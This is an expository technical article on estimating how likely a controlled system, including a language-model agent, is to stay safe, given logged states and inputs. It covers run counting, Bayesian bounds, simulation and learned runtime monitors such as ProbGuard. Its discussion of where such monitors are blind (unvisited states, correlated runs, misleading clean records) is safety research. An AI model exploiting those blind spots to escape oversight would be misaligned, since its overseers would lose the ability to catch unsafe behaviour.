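# Estimating the probability that a controlled system stays safe from its recorded states and inputs

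## What is estimated, and what the record leaves out

A controlled system consists of a process and a controller that acts on it step by step. Its safety probability is the chance that it avoids unsafe states for a given length of time. An engineer who knows how the process responds and what the controller will do in every situation can calculate this probability, but engineers often know much less. Neural networks and language models now control many systems, and a monitor (a program or person watching from outside) sees only which situations the system got into and what the controller did there. The problem is how much anyone can conclude about safety from such a record.

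### Plant, controller and log

Control engineers call the process the plant. It can be a room with a heater, a car following another car, or the file system on which a software agent works. At each step the plant is in some state, a description of the moment complete enough that, given the next input, the next step depends on nothing earlier. The controller applies an input, and the plant moves to a new state, partly by chance. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, write this as

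$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, v_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input, and $v_k$ a random disturbance with the same distribution at every step, independent of the earlier ones. The function $F$ and the disturbance together fix the transition kernel $T(x' \mid x, u)$, the probability that the next state is $x'$ when the controller applies $u$ in state $x$. (For states that vary continuously, the kernel assigns probabilities to sets of states, and the sums below become integrals.)

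A controller's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose its inputs. In the most general case, the choice can depend on the whole past and can be random. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. AI controllers tend to have policies of the general kind. For instance, a language-model agent reads its entire transcript before choosing its next tool call.

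In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat such a model as an opaque controller and the software around it as the plant. A transcript grows without limit, so they describe the plant by a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or whether an irreversible call has already gone through. The list has to include enough facts that, given those facts and the next tool call, the rest of the transcript would not improve the prediction of what the software will do. The controller can still use the whole transcript to choose the call.

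The plant and controller running together form the closed loop. Each run produces a history $x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, \dots$, and the log is the set of stored histories from earlier runs. Here the monitor has access to the exact states, which is an optimistic assumption. Several of the papers below also deal with noisy sensors.

### The safety probability

A safety specification states which runs count as safe. In the simplest case an engineer names a set of unsafe states, $X_u$, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps over which to judge the run. The safety probability is then

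$$P_{\text{safe}}(x_0,\pi) = \Pr\big(x_k \notin X_u \text{ for every } k = 0,\dots,H \;\big|\; x_0, \pi\big)$$

and one minus this is the failure probability. If the run may start from several states, Laurenti and Lahijanian take the lowest value over all of them. A frequency counted from a log averages over whichever starts happened to occur, so the two figures can differ even with unlimited data.

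The horizon needs to be finite because the probability of staying safe forever is zero if the disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as Gaussian noise can, and there is no region that the system is certain never to leave. Small risks accumulate, so a plant that fails with probability 0.001 at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, cite this accumulation as a problem with controllers that check safety only for the immediate future.

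With kernel and policy both known, the failure probability comes from a recursion that starts at the horizon and works backwards. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of being in an unsafe state at some point from step $k$ up to $H$, when the state at step $k$ is $x$. At the horizon nothing more can happen, so $V_H(x)$ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. For earlier steps,

$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in X_u \\ \sum_{x'} T\big(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x)\big)\, V_{k+1}(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

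and the safety probability is $1 - V_0(x_0)$. The formula is written for a deterministic Markov policy. A randomised policy adds an average over inputs, and a policy with memory needs a value for every history instead of every state. Abate, Prandini and colleagues gave an early account of finite-horizon safety as a value function of this sort in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008).

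The example from here on is a small invented plant with a start state and two intermediate states, G (good) and B (bad). A run lasts at most two steps.

| State | Input | Probability of failure | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go | 0.05 | G with 0.45, B with 0.50 |
| Start | stop | 0 | safe end |
| G | gentle | 0 | safe end |
| G | hard | 0.05 | safe end |
| B | gentle | 0.10 | safe end |
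| B | hard | 0.60 | safe end |

Suppose a controller chooses "go" at the start, "hard" in G and "gentle" in B. Working backwards, we get a failure probability of 0.05 in G and 0.10 in B, and therefore 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.1225 at the start. If the controller instead chose "hard" in B, the failure probability at the start would be 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.3725.

### Specifications that depend on order

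An unsafe set cannot express every requirement. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of one car following another. Within eight steps, the gap between them must fall to 3 or less and then stay there for three steps, and it must always stay between 0 and 10. Whether a gap of 5 is acceptable depends on the gaps that came before it.

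They handle this with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that has finitely many internal states and reads one symbol per step. A labelling function turns each situation on the road into a symbol. Three symbols are enough in the two-car case: one for a gap of at most 3, one for a gap between 3 and 10, and one for a gap outside the permitted range. The automaton moves between its internal states as it reads each symbol, and some of these states are marked as accepting. The designer can build it to accept either good prefixes, which are beginnings of runs that guarantee the requirement holds whatever follows, or bad prefixes, which are beginnings that violate the requirement whatever follows.

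The same recursion works if it runs over pairs $(x, q)$ instead of the plant's state $x$ alone, where $q$ is the automaton's internal state. If the automaton accepts bad prefixes, the unsafe set becomes the set of pairs in which $q$ is accepting. The table is larger because the number of plant states is multiplied by the number of automaton states. The monitor needs no extra information, because it can always compute $q$ by running the automaton on the observed history. A plain unsafe set is the special case in which the automaton records only whether the run has already failed.

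### Why the recursion cannot run on a record

Each line of the recursion requires $\pi_k(x)$ at every state the plant might be in at step $k$, but a run visits only one state per step. Zhong and Lavaei's paper explains the consequence for a supervisor, the component that sits between controller and plant and either accepts the controller's input or replaces it. In the middle of a run, the supervisor has neither the inputs the controller will give later nor those it would have given at earlier steps if the noise had carried the system somewhere else. The missing past inputs are easier to overlook but matter just as much, because $V_0$ averages over all the states that chance could have produced at step 1, including those the run did not visit.

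The gap is very large even in modest problems. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, study a heated room that must stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, in 40 steps of nine minutes. They divide the temperature range into 2,000 cells to make the computation finite. A Markov policy for this room is a table with 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 entries, and one run records 40 of them.

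If the policy is stationary, the table shrinks to 2,000 entries and each visit to a cell counts for all time steps. But the paper allows for controllers whose input in the same state changes with time, and if a controller has memory, one visit to a state may not help predict its input on the next. The paper also notes that if we could predict the controller's action in every state, we might be able to verify the controller directly and might not need the supervisor.

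In the small example, suppose the log holds three identical runs: "go", then G, then "hard", then a safe end. None of them visited B. Suppose also that the controller always gives the same input in the same state, so its inputs at the start and in G are known. The probability of such a run is then 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275, and the probability of three in a row is about 0.078. Neither figure depends on what the controller does in B. The log is therefore exactly as probable under the controller that fails in 12% of runs as under the one that fails in 37%, and no statistical analysis of these three runs alone can distinguish the two. It may be reasonable to guess that a controller that is rough in G is probably rough in B too, but that guess comes from a belief about controllers and would need its own support.

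All this assumes that the monitor has an accurate model of the plant. If it has to estimate one from the log, the log is even more misleading. In all three runs, "go" led to G and "hard" in G did no harm, so a model fitted to those frequencies gives a safety probability of 1.

### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

In the literature, phrases like "the probability of staying safe" refer to several different numbers, and it matters a good deal which one an author means.

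The whole-run probability is $1 - V_0^{\pi}(x_0)$, the chance that a run under the present controller stays safe from start to finish. It is relevant to deciding whether to put the controller into service. It depends only on the closed loop and its starting conditions, so events during a particular run don't change it. In the example, the failure probability at the start could be anywhere from 0.1225 to 0.3725, depending on what the controller does in B.

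During a run, the operator wants to know how likely the rest of it is to stay safe. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk function as the probability of violating the specification within the next $h$ steps, given the path so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated risk passes a threshold. The typical decision is whether to continue or stop. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway, where the monitor has to choose between landing and going around. The model leaves some choices open, such as how the vehicle moves, and the risk is the highest over every way of settling those choices, so it is partly a worst case.

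This rest-of-run probability can be high even when the controller's whole-run probability is low. Each of the three logged runs had a 95% chance of ending safely once it reached G. A monitor that reported 95% each time would have been correct, but its reports would have given no information about B, even though half of all runs that begin with "go" reach B.

A different number comes out if someone else takes the controls. The fallback controller is a verified controller that minimises the failure probability, and its value follows from the same recursion with a minimum over inputs in place of the policy:

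$$V_k^{\min}(x) = \min_{u} \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x, u)\, V_{k+1}^{\min}(x') \qquad \text{for } x \notin X_u$$

It measures whether the system can still be rescued, so a supervisor uses it to decide when to intervene and whether to risk an unverified input. In the example, the fallback fails with probability 0 from the start (where it chooses "stop"), 0 from G and 0.10 from B. If it takes over only after "go" has been applied, the failure probability as seen from the start is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10, and nothing the fallback does later can reduce it.

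Wang and colleagues, working in continuous time, use "long-term safety" for the probability under continued use of the current controller and "long-term avoidance" for the best probability available if future control may change. The two can differ widely in the heated room. Starting at 19.01 °C with a controller that never switches the heater on, the room got too cold in every one of a million simulated runs. With the fallback in charge throughout, it stayed in the permitted range in 99.18% of runs, but it would be wrong to report that figure as the first controller's safety.

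The remaining quantity is the worst case over all controllers, which the recursion computes by taking a maximum over the inputs that the operator permits. Baheri and Wei use it for software agents, where the permitted inputs are types of tool call and one of them, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task safely. The operator must decide which calls to allow in which circumstances, whatever model is making them. Because the bound covers every controller, the operator can install a new model without redoing the analysis, provided that the plant responds in the same way to the same call from any controller. A file system nearly meets this condition if the description of the call includes everything relevant, such as the path, but an environment that adapts to the agent's identity does not.

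In the example, the worst-case failure probability over all controllers is 0.3725 from the start, 0.05 from G and 0.60 from B. The value from the start equals the highest failure probability consistent with the log, but only because the logged controller happened to choose the most dangerous input in every state where its input was recorded. If the log had shown "gentle" in G, the failure probability of any controller consistent with it would have been at most 0.35, while the worst case over all controllers would still have been 0.3725.

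At every state and step, the true failure probability under the present controller lies between the fallback's value and the worst case, provided the controller uses only permitted inputs. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that a deterministic Markov policy achieves the lowest failure probability, and Baheri and Wei prove the corresponding result for the highest. A controller that reads its whole transcript therefore can't do better or worse than the extremes computed from states alone. Computing both limits requires a model of the plant but no knowledge of the policy, so they can be computed even when the controller is a language model. The whole-run and rest-of-run probabilities do depend on the policy, and the unvisited states matter for them.

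### What each method has to know

Methods for estimating these quantities differ in how much prior knowledge they require. Those that require less usually need more data or give looser estimates.

| Method | Must know the plant? | Must know the policy? | What it uses besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward recursion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Counting safe runs | No | No | A verdict, safe or failed, on each logged run |
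| Predictors learned from logged runs | No | No | Logged runs with their outcomes |
| Bounds over every policy that fits the record | Yes | No | The inputs in the record |
| Supervisor with a safe fallback | Yes | No | The current history and the power to replace an input |
| Bound from logs for any controller | Only which next states are possible, not their probabilities | No | Logged transitions and a list of permitted inputs |

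## Counting safe runs

The simplest estimate of the safety probability is the share of logged runs that met the specification. If $k$ of $n$ runs failed, the estimated failure probability is $k/n$. This estimate uses only whether each run was safe, not the recorded states and inputs.

Unvisited states stop the backward recursion, but counting safe runs still works because each run is a sample of the whole closed loop. Chance and the controller together determine which states a run enters. If the runs are independent, and future runs will have the same controller, plant and starting conditions, then rare states appear in the log in their true proportion. If none of many runs entered a state, probably few future runs will, so the controller's behaviour there can add little to the failure probability.

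Suppose a controller fails whenever it reaches one state and never fails otherwise, and one run in a thousand reaches that state. A log of 150 runs has an 86% chance of not including the state. When that happens, the monitor's estimate of the failure probability is zero, which is wrong, but a claim that the probability is below 2% would still be true.

### The exact bound

The number of failures in $n$ independent runs has a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, $p_U$, is the failure probability at which a log with $k$ failures or fewer would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

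$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If there were no failures, only the first term remains. Then $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, and

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the $3/n$ rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

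| Safe runs, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| 1,050 | 0.00285 | 0.00286 |
| 2,995,731 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

(A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit after a failure-free log to about $3.7/n$.)

The first row is the log of the small example plant, with its three safe runs through G. The bound of 63.2% is correct but useless, since the plant model alone shows that no controller can fail more than 37.25% of the time. It takes seven safe runs to bring the bound below 37.25%. In the last row, a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs if all are safe, and about 4.7 million if one fails. For a log of 150 runs, one failure raises the bound from 2.0% to 3.1%.

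The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. If the true failure probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing this many safe runs in a row would be at most 5%. For the controller with one bad state, the bound falls to the true failure probability of 0.001 only after 2,995 safe runs, and the controller would complete that many without a failure only 5% of the time. The guarantee also requires the monitor to fix the number of runs in advance. A developer who restarts the count after every failure and reports the first long streak will eventually get a low bound for almost any controller.

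### Where the count goes wrong

A count estimates the whole-run probability, not the risk in the present state. The monitor could count only the logged runs that passed through the present state, but this can leave very few runs to count. The three-run log has no visits to B, so its bound there is 1.

The bound can also fail badly when the same condition affects many runs. Suppose that one week in ten is icy, and that a car's controller fails in half its runs on ice and never otherwise, so its overall failure probability is 5%. If an engineer collects 150 runs in a single week, nine times out of ten there will be no failures and the "95%" bound will be 2%. The bound is therefore wrong 90% of the time instead of 5%, because all 150 runs sample the weather of only one week.

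Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs often change gradually, so once they enter a region that the software handles badly, they tend to stay there. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. The surroundings may also get steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Independence is more plausible when the software acts rarely and both it and its surroundings reset between actions. Agent runs that share a memory file or a working directory do not meet this condition.

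For similar reasons, one long run can't be counted as many separate short ones. The heated room of the previous section has a horizon of six hours, so an engineer might cut a run of 37.5 days into 150 pieces of that length, but each piece would start at the temperature where the last one ended. If the controller usually keeps the room near 20 °C, hardly any piece starts at 19.01 °C, so the 150 verdicts are little help in estimating the probability that a run starting there stays safe. If the controller has memory, its contents also carry over from one piece to the next.

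Dividing the record into smaller trials makes it harder to treat them as independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, giving 50,000 trials in their example. They note that successive decisions may be coupled, so independence is at best an approximation.

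### Adding prior evidence

Few developers can collect three million runs, but many have other evidence, such as design reviews, proofs about a component or the record of similar systems. Bayesian inference lets them use it. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure probability $X$, and updates it on the log. "95% confidence" then means instead that, given the prior and the log, the probability that $X$ is below the bound is 0.95.

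The uniform prior, a common default, treats every value of $X$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a failure-free log, it gives nearly the same bound as the classical method, with $n+1$ in place of $n$. It also gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ that the next $m$ runs are all safe. After 150 safe runs, the probability that the next 150 are all safe is therefore only about one half.

The uniform prior is convenient, but it implies beliefs that perhaps nobody holds, such as a 99% probability that the controller fails in more than 1% of runs. These beliefs strongly affect the answer when the log contains few or no failures. Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in 2011 to avoid this problem. In CBI, the assessor makes only the statements about $X$ that the evidence supports, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those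 statements gives.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) is a longer treatment that counts each mile as one trial. Before any road test, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the probability of a fatal event per mile is at most an engineering goal $\epsilon$. After $n$ miles with no fatality, the assessor wants to claim a weaker bound $p > \epsilon$ on that probability.

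The worst prior has two points. It puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, because of all the values that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above $p$, where it counts against the claim and still makes a clean record as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\text{confidence that } X \text{ is within } p \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

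The paper sets $p$ at the 2013 rate for American human drivers, 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles, and the goal at a hundredth of that. The classical calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor is initially 90% confident that the system meets the goal, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. For a bound of one in a million runs, with the goal again a hundredth of the bound, the same formula gives about 755,000 safe runs at 90% initial confidence and 5.2 million at 10%.

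The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, so it is justified only if the assessor can defend that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a halt, which engineers can verify by conventional means even if the driving software is a neural network. An opaque controller without such a subsystem gives the assessor much less basis for prior confidence. Under these assumptions, even an arbitrarily long record without failures cannot justify a bound below $\epsilon$.

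Failures greatly increase the mileage needed under conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). With one fatality in the record and 90% prior confidence, supporting a claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles requires 3.88 billion miles of driving, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

The method can also bound the chance that the next $m$ uses of a program all succeed, which is often closer to what an operator wants to know. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests would justify 99% confidence in 46 further successes. The uniform prior requires 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of $X$, and assumes the worst case within each range, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on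 where the ranges begin and end. So about nine tenths of the tests that CBI requires here make up for leaving out detail in the uniform prior that the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

Testers often repair a fault and restart the count. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, the required total with one recorded failure is then 9,229 tests instead of 4,602.

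Recording failures in less detail can make an assessment less cautious. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it has raised one false alarm, and the assessor's prior knowledge concerns only the total failure probability. That knowledge allows for the possibility that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers. The false alarm would then prove that this monitor is not a good one, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. If the log had recorded only "one failure", a finite number of further successes would have restored the confidence. The assessor therefore needs prior evidence about each kind of failure separately and a log that records which kind occurred.

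### When safe runs are correlated

So far, every formula has treated the runs as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relax this with a model by Klotz in which the outcome of each run depends on the one before. Any given run fails with probability $x$, but a run that follows a failure fails with probability $\lambda$. The probability of $n$ safe runs in a row is then

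$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda = x$, the runs are independent and this becomes $(1-x)^n$. When $\lambda = 1$, all the runs have the same outcome and it becomes $1-x$ for any $n$. A million safe runs then give no more evidence than one, and the classical 95% bound on $x$ is 0.95.

Moderate correlation weakens the bound less. At $\lambda = 0.5$, failures come in clusters of two on average, and the bound from 150 safe runs rises from 2.0% to 3.8%, roughly what 75 independent runs would have given. But safe runs alone aren't enough to estimate $\lambda$, because the log has no failures from which to judge whether they cluster.

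Salako and Zhao therefore also give the assessor a prior on the correlation, such as a 5% probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated. As safe runs accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the bound at first rises much as it does under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens however small the initial doubt about independence.

Suppose a million safe runs are used to test the claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. A good controller that fails independently once in 100,000 runs would produce this record with probability about 0.00005. A controller that fails slightly more often than the claim allows, but whose runs either all stay safe or all fail, would produce it with probability about 0.9999. The second explanation seemed unlikely before the runs, but it fits the record far better.

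The fall towards zero is a useful warning, but it does not predict what a reasonable person would conclude, because no assessor needs to believe anything as extreme as the worst-case prior, which also changes with the length of the log. Salako and Zhao point to two ordinary causes of suspiciously clean records: test cases that are too easy, and a checker that misses failures. More runs of the same kind would not expose either problem.

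Salako and Zhao find a better outcome when the software may have no faults at all, as with simple protection systems in nuclear plants. A fault-free program always produces a clean record, so a long clean record cannot count against it. The worst-case confidence then levels off at a value set by the prior. With 70% prior confidence that the program has no faults and 5% in positive correlation, their formula gives a ceiling of about 93%, so even an endless clean record would not raise confidence to 95%. Nobody can plausibly claim a 70% chance that a large neural network has no faults.

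### Simulating rare failures

With a simulator, engineers can find rare failures without waiting for them to occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) writes the failure probability as an average over disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, the random events during a run, such as gusts or other drivers' moves. The simulator turns each sequence of disturbances into a run, and the engineer checks whether the run failed. If the simulator draws disturbances at their natural rates, this method is the same as counting runs and equally slow.

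In importance sampling, the engineer draws the disturbances from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failed run by $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, where $p$ is the natural distribution. Suppose a plant fails only if a gust strikes at both of two steps, and each gust has probability 0.001. The failure probability is one in a million. If the simulator instead produces each gust with probability 0.5, a quarter of the runs fail. Each failed run has weight $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million, and the average over all runs is again one in a million. A thousand simulated runs give this figure to within about 5%, whereas plain counting would need over 300 million for the same precision. However, $q$ may make one kind of failure common and leave another as rare as before. The estimate is then usually too low, and the results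 do not reveal the error.

Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the disturbances. For the heated room, the engineer might start many runs at 20 °C and save the simulator's state whenever the temperature falls to 19.6 °C. The engineer then starts new runs from the saved states, saves the state of those that reach 19.3 °C, and repeats the process down to 19 °C. If one run in a hundred at each of the three stages reaches the next temperature, the failure probability is about one in a million, and a few thousand runs are enough for a rough estimate.

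Both techniques need a simulator that is accurate for unusual events and a controller that the engineer can query in any state the simulator produces. In splitting, the saved state must also include the controller's memory. A log cannot replace the controller, because once a simulated gust pushes the plant off the recorded path, the next logged input is no longer the one the controller would have given. Similar weights can adapt logs from one controller to another, but only where the two controllers' inputs overlap. A language model that the engineer can call at will meets the requirement for the controller.

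## Predictors learned from logged runs

A learned predictor takes the latest observation, or the last few, and estimates the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. It uses more of the record than counting safe runs, which gives a probability for a whole run but little information about the risk in the current state. Building it requires no separate model of the plant or the controller, because it learns from logged runs how the two behave together.

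If the policy is stationary and depends only on the current state, the probability that the closed loop moves from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$P(x' \mid x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, T(x' \mid x, u)$$

where $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the probability that the controller applies $u$ in state $x$. The states then form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. An engineer can estimate $P$ from pairs of successive states in the log without ever separating $\pi$ from $T$, so the log does not even have to include the inputs. Once $P$ is available, the backward recursion works as before. The result holds only for that controller on that plant, so a new controller needs a new log.

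### Fitting a chain and looking up the answer

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, built such a monitor for a drone. In their example, the drone flies between two points while exchanging messages with a control tower, and hills or interference may disrupt the link. The log records when the drone comes within 100 metres of its destination and when it sends its position to the tower. Neither event reveals the terrain or the condition of the link, so they use a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are not directly observed but produce observable events with certain probabilities.

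The monitor takes four steps to build:

1. Simulate 10,000 flights and join their event sequences into one, with a marker at the start and end of each flight. Without the markers, the model would learn false transitions from the end of one flight to the start of the next.
2. Fit the hidden Markov model with the Baum-Welch algorithm. The algorithm starts from guessed probabilities, works out how likely each hidden state was at each step given the recorded events, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. The transition probabilities between hidden states then serve as the chain.
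3. Translate the specification into an automaton and pair its states with those of the chain, as in the two-car example. Zhou and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which judges endless runs by which of its states keep recurring.
4. Compute the probability of meeting the specification from every pair. Some groups of pairs are impossible to leave, and these get probability 1 or 0 according to whether the automaton accepts them. The probability of any other pair is the average over its successors, which gives a set of linear equations.

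All this happens before the flight. At runtime the monitor follows the events from pair to pair and reads the probability from a table.

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues used a rule for a drone over hostile territory. The drone must not receive an abnormal instruction during a critical task, and once the task is not running, the task must never start. The chain gave a 72.59% chance of meeting this rule from the start. Of 200 test runs of 1,000 steps each, 140 (70%) ended in a pair with probability 1 of meeting the rule, and the other 60 ended in a pair with probability 0.

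The agreement is encouraging, but 200 runs would fit any true probability from about 63% to 76%. The comparison also covers only the starting state, where simply counting runs would have worked as well. It does not test the probabilities in the middle of a flight, which are the reason to build the monitor. The 140 runs had broken no rule in 1,000 steps, but no finite run can prove that something will never happen, so the certainty that they never would comes from the learned chain.

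That certainty can depend on small probabilities. In the worked example with the tower, the fitted model has two states that it almost never leaves, with a 0.997 and 0.999 probability of staying at each step. The chain used in the calculation rounds both to 1.00, which makes the states permanent. If 0.997 were correct, the drone would have only about a 5% chance of staying in that state for 1,000 steps. The small probabilities of leaving may be artefacts of the fitting, but if they are real, they matter a great deal over a long horizon.

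### Chains for language-model agents

Monitors for language-model agents can fit a chain to yes-or-no facts like those Baheri and Wei use. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state of the chain.

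The simplest estimate of a transition probability is its share of the recorded moves out of a state. This gives zero to any move that happens not to be in the log, so ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant $\alpha$ to every count:

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the total out of $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. An expert supplies the list of possible moves, and the paper sets $\alpha = 1$. When the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

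Wang and Wei tested this on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They fitted each chain to 30 runs.

| Monitor's action | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
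| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting removes 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 82% of the completed tasks. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the difference between the two reductions is a better measure of the predictor. At a threshold of 0.5, the reductions are 47% and 31%, which means the predictions carry some information. Warnings do better, with reductions of 65% and 20%. However, an agent that has read a warning may behave differently from the agent in the log, so the chain may no longer describe it.

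They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no alarms on safe runs, and its average warning in each of the seven dangerous scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but ProbGuard then raised an alarm on every safe run too, so its alarms did not distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones.

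These results measure how useful the alarms are, not how accurate the probabilities are. Thirty runs are too few to guarantee that a reported 0.86 means an 86% chance of safety. By the paper's calculation, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and, with smoothing, between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks.

Even then, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts make the process a Markov chain. Suppose that an agent always turns the stove off if it turned it on itself, but never does if it found it already on. The facts listed above are the same in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the chain gives a 50% chance of failure in each, when the true chance is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. More runs would not correct this. The monitor would also need to track who turned the stove on.

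The facts a monitor relies on may also be uncertain. A detector of personal data, for instance, may miss some cases. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that an agent violates a security rule under the worst possible correlation between such errors. Correlation matters because two detectors that each miss 2% of cases will both miss the same case 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, but 2% of the time if they fail on the same cases. On benchmarks for agents that use a terminal or call tools, Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods achieved.

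AgentGuard, another system from 2025, also moves agent checks from before release to runtime, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026). The paper finds that most monitoring work offers local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and evidence that an auditor could use.

### What a learned chain gives for state B

The log of the small example plant holds three runs, each going from the start to G and then to a safe end. Suppose the engineer knows which moves are possible but not their probabilities. From the start, the plant can move to G, B, failure or a safe end, and from G or B it can move to failure or a safe end. The table compares the fitted chain's failure probabilities with the true ones for the two controllers from the first section.

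| | From the start | In G | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain without smoothing | 0 | 0 | no entry |
| Chain with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Chain with $\alpha = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Truth, "gentle" in B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Truth, "hard" in B | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Without smoothing, the chain contains no information about B. With smoothing, the estimate for B is $\alpha/(2\alpha)$, or one half, whatever the value of $\alpha$ and whatever the controller does there. It depends only on how the engineer divided up the states, and would be one third if the engineer had listed two kinds of safe end instead of one. The estimate for the start ranges from 0 to 0.33 on the same three runs, depending only on $\alpha$.

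An implementation may also drop B altogether. The pseudocode in ProbGuard keeps only the states that occur in the logged runs, so B would have no entry. The accompanying text includes every combination of the yes-or-no facts, which would give B an entry based entirely on smoothing.

A longer log solves the problem in this plant, because half of all runs that begin with "go" reach B. A hundred such runs would include about 50 visits to B, enough to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 60%. But they would probably include no visits to a state that only one run in a thousand reaches.

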